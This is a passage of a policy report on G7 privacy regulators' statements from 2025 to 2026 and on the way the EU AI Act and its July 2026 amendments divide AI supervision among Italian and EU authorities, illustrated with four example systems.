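Canada's privacy commissioner hosted the next roundtable on 18 and 19 June 2025. The members adopted one statement, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Promoting Responsible Innovation and Protecting Children by Prioritizing Privacy* (2025), which mentions AI only once. Its main argument is an economic one, that privacy helps innovation because people will trust and use new products if companies protect their data.

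That is plausible for a bank or a health app, but the regulators offer no evidence for it, and many popular services have poor privacy. The argument is especially weak for children's products, because a child who loves a toy will not stop using it over its data practices. The regulators also say there will "always" be a workable way to achieve the promise of technology while respecting privacy. Judging by the bear's conversation logs, though, companies sometimes have to give something up to respect privacy.

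The passages on children are more useful. They suggest that companies turn off or limit tracking of users they know are children, explain their practices in age-appropriate language, and avoid designs that push children into poor privacy choices. They also cover parental consent, which the Rome statement had not mentioned, and note that every G7 jurisdiction requires it for at least some uses of children's data.

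A footnote in the Japanese text of the statement names Melissa Holyoak as the FTC commissioner who attended and adds that the full commission had not voted on the statement. The Rome footnote, which also appears on the children's statement, did not include this.

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2025) also announced work by their emerging technologies group on connected home devices and AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. At a virtual meeting in December, they committed to joint projects on agents and smart glasses, according to MLex's *Agentic AI, data transfers among G7 privacy authorities' 2026 projects* (2025).

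### Paris, June 2026

Age checks had become a political priority by the time CNIL hosted the regulators in Paris on 25 and 26 June 2026. Four weeks earlier, the G7's digital ministers had called effective age assurance "key" to a safer internet for minors. Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age.

The regulators were more cautious about age assurance. In their *Statement for Privacy-Preserving Age Assurance* (2026), the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities describe it as one tool among several, along with parental controls and digital literacy, and warn that indiscriminate use could threaten people's rights. They see a place for it where a law sets a minimum age, or where less intrusive measures would not protect children as well.

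The statement partly answers the question the Rome text left open. The regulators say companies should collect only the data they need to determine age, use the result for nothing else, and not let the check become a way to identify or track people. The method should also be accurate, reliable and secure. But the regulators do not recommend a method or say how many errors are acceptable, and their requirements are hard to meet together. Replika's age gate, for example, collected very little data but hardly worked. One alternative is for an outside company to check a document and tell the website only that the user is over 18. The website then receives almost no personal data, but the outside company has handled the document and must itself be trustworthy.

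The ICO led the paper on connected home devices, which covers smart televisions, voice assistants and toys. In some of its ten principles, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities ask manufacturers to switch off location tracking and behavioural advertising by default, to make it obvious when a device is listening, and to find ways of informing children when a device has no screen. They also expect manufacturers to take responsibility when sharing data with suppliers. These measures would all help with the bear's microphone, but the paper does not mention AI or give guidance on what the bear may say.

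The members also discussed AI agents, including their autonomy, their complicated supply chains and the loss of human involvement in decisions. Despite plans made in December, they issued no joint statement on agents, as A&O Shearman's *G7 data protection and privacy authorities discuss key data protection issues* confirms. In the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities' *Communiqué* (2026), they promise only to keep sharing information. The FTC will chair the next roundtable in the United States in 2027, according to CNIL's *Emerging technologies and the protection of children* (2026).

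### Deepfakes and the new European ban

The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities noted in Paris that AI applications now make it easy to create intimate deepfakes of people, including children, without their consent. They cited enforcement by some members and advice that parents should share fewer pictures of their children online, but did not agree on any joint action.

The Garante is one of the members that have acted. In 2025 it provisionally restricted data processing by the company behind Clothoff, an app that generates nude images of people, as Garante (2026) reports. The company is based in the British Virgin Islands, where an Italian authority may struggle to enforce an order.

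The EU went further in July 2026, when the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the AI Act, added two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), one covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The second allows a defence under national law for people who have a right to handle such material.

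Besides apps made for the purpose, both prohibitions cover a general image generator if such results are reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable, proportionate and effective safeguards". A developer therefore cannot avoid the prohibitions simply by saying that it never intended its model to undress anyone. It is still uncertain how many failures a developer can have before its safeguards stop counting as effective.

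The regulators had named nudified images as a danger in Rome almost two years earlier, but there is no evidence that their statement led to the ban. Data protection law depends on someone's personal data, so when an AI system produces sexual images of a child who does not exist, a DPA might have no identifiable victim whose data it could protect. The prohibition on child sexual abuse material could cover that case because it applies to what the system can generate.

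## Who supervises AI under the EU AI Act, 2024 to 2026

The EU had granted part of the regulators' request before they made it in Rome. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, put the European Data Protection Supervisor in charge of supervising AI in the EU's own institutions. It required some sensitive uses to be supervised by a data protection authority or an equally independent body, and let member states decide who would supervise most of the rest. Italy, which hosted the Rome meeting, gave the main supervisory role to a cybersecurity agency.

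The Rome statement could not have shaped rules that predate it, and decisions made after it were not necessarily influenced by it. More than six months before the meeting, the Garante had already asked to supervise AI in Italy, and its 2026 opinion on Italy's draft rules does not mention the statement.

### The choice the Act left to governments

Article 70 requires each member state to name at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify AI systems, and at least one market surveillance authority, which checks the systems themselves. Both must work independently and impartially. They also need staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity and risks to health and safety, according to the passages that Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes quote. Article 70 does not favour DPAs over other candidates.

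The European Commission's *Article 74* gives the more specific rules for certain high-risk systems:

- For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the supervisor is normally the authority that checks the product.
- For AI that financial institutions use in direct connection with their services, it is normally their financial supervisor.
- For AI in EU institutions, it is the EDPS, except when the Court of Justice is acting as a court.
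- For certain uses in policing, border control, justice and elections, it is a DPA or another authority that meets the same conditions.

The last rule, Article 74(8), takes its conditions from the EU directive on data protection in policing. The authority may not take instructions from anyone, it needs its own staff and budget, and its members must be appointed through a transparent procedure. A government can therefore choose an authority other than its DPA, but it cannot assign supervision of these uses to an agency that takes orders from a minister. This supports the regulators' Rome argument about independence better than their argument about experience, since a new authority could qualify.

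A DPA that becomes a market surveillance authority gains powers that privacy law does not give it. Under data protection law, it can examine, for example, whether the police had a right to process people's faces. Under the AI Act, it can also check whether the face recognition system is accurate and robust enough. The developer must give it any documentation, training data and test data that it needs. The authority can demand the source code only if it cannot assess the system without the code and other checks have proved insufficient.

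The EDPS supervises every kind of AI system the Act covers in EU institutions. If an EU agency screens job applicants with AI, the EDPS supervises it as both a data protection authority and an AI authority. An Italian ministry that bought the same software would deal with two different bodies.

Article 77 originally gave a weaker role to public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including DPAs and equality bodies. They could demand the documents that the Act requires for systems in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. If the documents were not enough to establish whether someone had broken the law, these bodies could ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests. Each country had to publicly list these bodies by 2 November 2024.

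A month after the Rome meeting, EDPB chair Talus wrote to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for supervising general-purpose AI models and some AI systems. The letter, *Response to the letter on European Data Protection Board (EDPB) statement* (2024), was mainly about cooperation, but one sentence drew the office's attention to "the need for taking due account" of Article 74(8) and referred to a statement in which the board had already made the point. Talus also invited the office to a board meeting and offered to discuss guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. She was replying to a letter dated 29 August, so the exchange had begun before the Rome meeting.

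The AI Office could do little about the request, because national governments choose their own authorities. But the Commission can object when a planned national law conflicts with EU law, as it had done with Italy the day before.

### Italy's choice

The Garante had wanted to be Italy's sole AI supervisor. On 25 March 2024, twelve days after the European Parliament approved the AI Act, it adopted a formal appeal to Italy's parliament and government, Stanzione's *Segnalazione al Parlamento e al Governo sull'Autorità per l'i.a* (2024). Stanzione, the Garante's president, argued that his authority was independent, already dealt with automated decisions under the GDPR, and would have to supervise the personal data in AI systems anyway. He said a single authority would spare companies duplicate paperwork and avoid disputes over who was responsible. He also warned that an Italian law naming another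 body without safeguarding the Garante's powers would be unlawful, because the EU's treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantee independent supervision of data protection.

The case for simplicity is good for a hiring tool but weaker for a medical device, whose maker already answers to a safety authority. The legal warning also allows a government to name another authority, as long as it leaves the Garante's existing powers alone.

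Stanzione also overstated what the Act required. He presented DPAs as the only bodies for which it reserved a role, and quoted Article 74(8) without the option of choosing another authority, which the final Act contains. In July 2026 he still told parliament that Article 74(8) "imposes" the choice of the Garante (*Audizione del Presidente del Garante per la protezione dei dati personali*). Italy had to find a sufficiently independent authority for these uses, and the Garante was an obvious candidate, but the Act did not name it.

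In its bill of May 2024, the government proposed two of its own agencies: AgID, the agency for digital government, and ACN, the national cybersecurity agency. By August the Garante had responded with an opinion, *Parere su uno schema di disegno di legge recante disposizioni e deleghe* (2024), in which it took note of the government's choice and repeated its earlier view, but also asked for several smaller roles. It wanted to supervise the uses in Article 74(8), sit on the committee coordinating the authorities, and receive AgID's and ACN's files when a case raised data protection issues. It also asked to be the body that authorises the police to use live face recognition in public places.

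The Commission objected on 5 November 2024. According to Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes, the Commission reminded Italy that its AI authorities must be as independent as the policing directive requires. The three groups were campaigning for a new authority and took this as support for their view that AgID and ACN were unsuitable. Both agencies carry out government policy, and the prime minister's office chooses their heads.

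It is hard to tell from the groups' account how far the Commission's objection went. The Act applies the directive's conditions only to the uses in Article 74(8). If the Commission meant only those uses, Italy could satisfy it by giving supervision of them to the Garante and leaving everything else with the agencies. If it meant all national AI authorities, as the groups believe, ACN would have trouble qualifying for any of the work. Article 70 requires authorities to act independently but does not refer to the directive.

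Italy's parliament kept the two agencies, and Law 132 of 23 September 2025 made AgID the notifying authority and ACN the main market surveillance authority. The law came seven weeks after the deadline for EU countries to publish their authorities' contact details.

The details were left to decrees, and on 10 June 2026 the government gave preliminary approval to the one on the authorities' powers. The draft, which appears in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), confirms ACN as the general supervisor and adds four other authorities: the Bank of Italy, the securities regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS for parts of finance, and the Garante for the uses in Article 74(8). This fits the narrower reading of the Commission's objection, but the Garante had asked for the same thing in August 2024, so the objection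 may not have been the reason.

Putting the Garante in charge of the most sensitive uses leaves the argument about independence unresolved. In July 2026 Numerico, a philosopher of technology at Roma Tre University, told a parliamentary committee that the two agencies are not autonomous from the government (*Audizione informale commissione Trasporti sull'atto del Governo n. 421*, 2026). This matters most when the government itself uses AI. If a ministry used a model to decide who receives a welfare benefit, ACN would have to check that model, even though the prime minister's office chose ACN's head.

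The government was in a hurry. It sent the draft to the Senate on 3 July without waiting for the Garante's opinion, which followed on 14 July. The Garante's *Parere su uno schema di decreto legislativo di adeguamento della normativa interna* (2026) was favourable, but on four conditions:

1. The Garante should be able to issue guidelines in its area, as the draft allows the other authorities to do.
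2. It should follow its own existing procedure for fines, including the rules on where the money goes.
3. The decree should settle who is liable for the Garante's work as a certifier.
4. The Garante should take part in Italy's "regulatory sandbox", a supervised environment for testing new AI systems, whenever a project uses personal data.

The third condition concerns the assessment of biometric systems. Some of these systems need an outside assessment before use, and the Article 74(8) supervisor carries it out when the user is a police or immigration authority. The Garante could therefore approve a face recognition system and later have to investigate it for misidentifying people. A finding against the system might then expose the Garante's own mistake. The Act lets Italy choose between making the state directly liable for the assessment and having the Garante take out insurance. Stanzione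 prefers direct state liability.

The fourth condition is hard to dispute, because the AI Act itself requires countries to involve DPAs in such projects.

In Rome the regulators had asked governments for enough staff and money to work on AI, but the Italian draft provides no new funding. Stanzione complained to parliament of a "dramatic" mismatch between the Garante's growing list of duties and its small staff. He also regretted that the Garante had not received the general role, although that role would have brought far more work.

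*Diritto e nuove tecnologie* (2026), Orlando and Zampone's survey of digital law, covers EU legislation published as recently as 24 July 2026 and still describes the decree as a draft. It is unclear whether the government has adopted it since.

### The July 2026 amendments

While Italy was dividing up the work, the EU changed how much of it national authorities would have through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its largest change to supervision, in Article 75, gives the AI Office exclusive authority over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own language model. The Office already had powers over these systems, but they were not exclusive. It now also has exclusive authority over AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine.

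As exceptions, national authorities still supervise AI in products with their own safety rules, in critical infrastructure and in the administration of justice. They also supervise systems that police forces and border authorities provide themselves, and systems that financial institutions provide themselves for their financial services.

These exceptions are narrower than Article 74(8), so the amendment seems to take some work away from DPAs. The exception for justice does not extend to elections, although Annex III puts the two in the same category. If a company used its own general-purpose model to build a system for influencing how people vote, the AI Office would supervise the company. The AI Office is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, whereas the Act had required an independent authority for such systems. The exception for policing covers systems that the police provide, but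 not a tool that a company builds on its own model and sells to them. The Garante would then supervise only police use of the tool.

There are good reasons to centralise supervision. A chatbot is the same product in Rome and Dublin, yet 27 authorities could each reach a different conclusion about it. Arguments about jurisdiction can also take a lot of time, as the dispute over whether Italy or Ireland should handle the ChatGPT case shows.

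The drawback is that a national authority can no longer act on its own against the developer under the AI Act. If it suspects a violation, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The Garante could still try to move as quickly as it did when it banned ChatGPT in 2023, because the amended Act doesn't change the GDPR, but only over a data protection problem.

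The Omnibus also changed how rights-protecting bodies obtain documents. Under the amended Article 77, they must now ask the market surveillance authority, which must get the documents from the company if necessary and pass them on "without undue delay". The wording no longer limits requests to high-risk systems in Annex III, so these bodies can ask about more systems. The change should matter less to DPAs than to equality bodies without strong investigative powers, because a DPA can still demand information directly under the GDPR when a case involves personal data.

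In Italy, this would usually mean the Garante asks ACN. The Garante asked in August 2024 to be on the Article 77 list, and in July 2026 it was still writing that the list would have to include it.

The Omnibus delayed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for systems listed in Annex III, originally due to apply from August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products apply from August 2028. In June, P.Sol. had warned in the Il Sole 24 Ore article *Italia steps up efforts on the AI Act* that Italy might have to update its decrees before they were fully in operation.

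The delay gives the Garante time to find staff for its new role. It also allows police forces to use high-risk systems for another year without meeting the Act's standards for accuracy or human oversight. Data protection law still applies in the meantime, and so do the Act's bans, including the new one on systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

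### Four systems in Italy

Suppose that the Italian decree takes effect as drafted and that the high-risk duties already apply. Four common kinds of system would then have four different supervisors under the AI Act:

| System | Supervisor | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition | Garante | Article 74(8) covers biometric systems for law enforcement |
| Hiring tool | ACN | It is high-risk, but no special authority covers it |
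| A bank's credit scoring | Bank of Italy | It is directly connected to a financial service |
| Chatbot built by its model's developer | AI Office | Article 75 makes the office's authority exclusive |

For police face recognition, the Garante would check both the system and the police's handling of personal data. A companion decree, also in draft in June, lets a public prosecutor decide when officers may use live recognition, P.Sol. reports, so the Garante did not get the power it had asked for in 2024. The draft allows live recognition for prevention only in exceptional cases, such as a terrorist threat or a search for a missing person. After a crime, police could also run images of a suspect through recognition systems at places such as stadiums, where cameras may store biometric data for seven days.

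A supermarket chain that ranks job applicants with AI would answer to ACN for its use of the tool. The Garante could still ask, under the GDPR, whether the chain had told applicants about the ranking and had a right to use their data. If the tool's maker had built it on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would supervise the maker while ACN still supervised the chain, so one rejected applicant's complaint could concern all three authorities.

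Under the draft, the Bank of Italy and the other financial regulators would supervise only AI used for credit scoring or for assessing risks and prices in life and health insurance. If a bank used AI to hire cashiers, ACN would supervise that system. ACN would presumably also supervise a telephone company's AI system for scoring its customers' creditworthiness, since a telephone company is not a financial institution.

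The chatbot's supervisor depends on who made the model. If an Italian start-up built a similar chatbot on another company's model, ACN would normally supervise it instead of the AI Office. Data protection authorities (DPAs) would enforce the GDPR in both cases. If either chatbot output a false criminal record for someone in Italy, he could complain to the Garante, though another country's DPA might lead the investigation under the one-stop shop.
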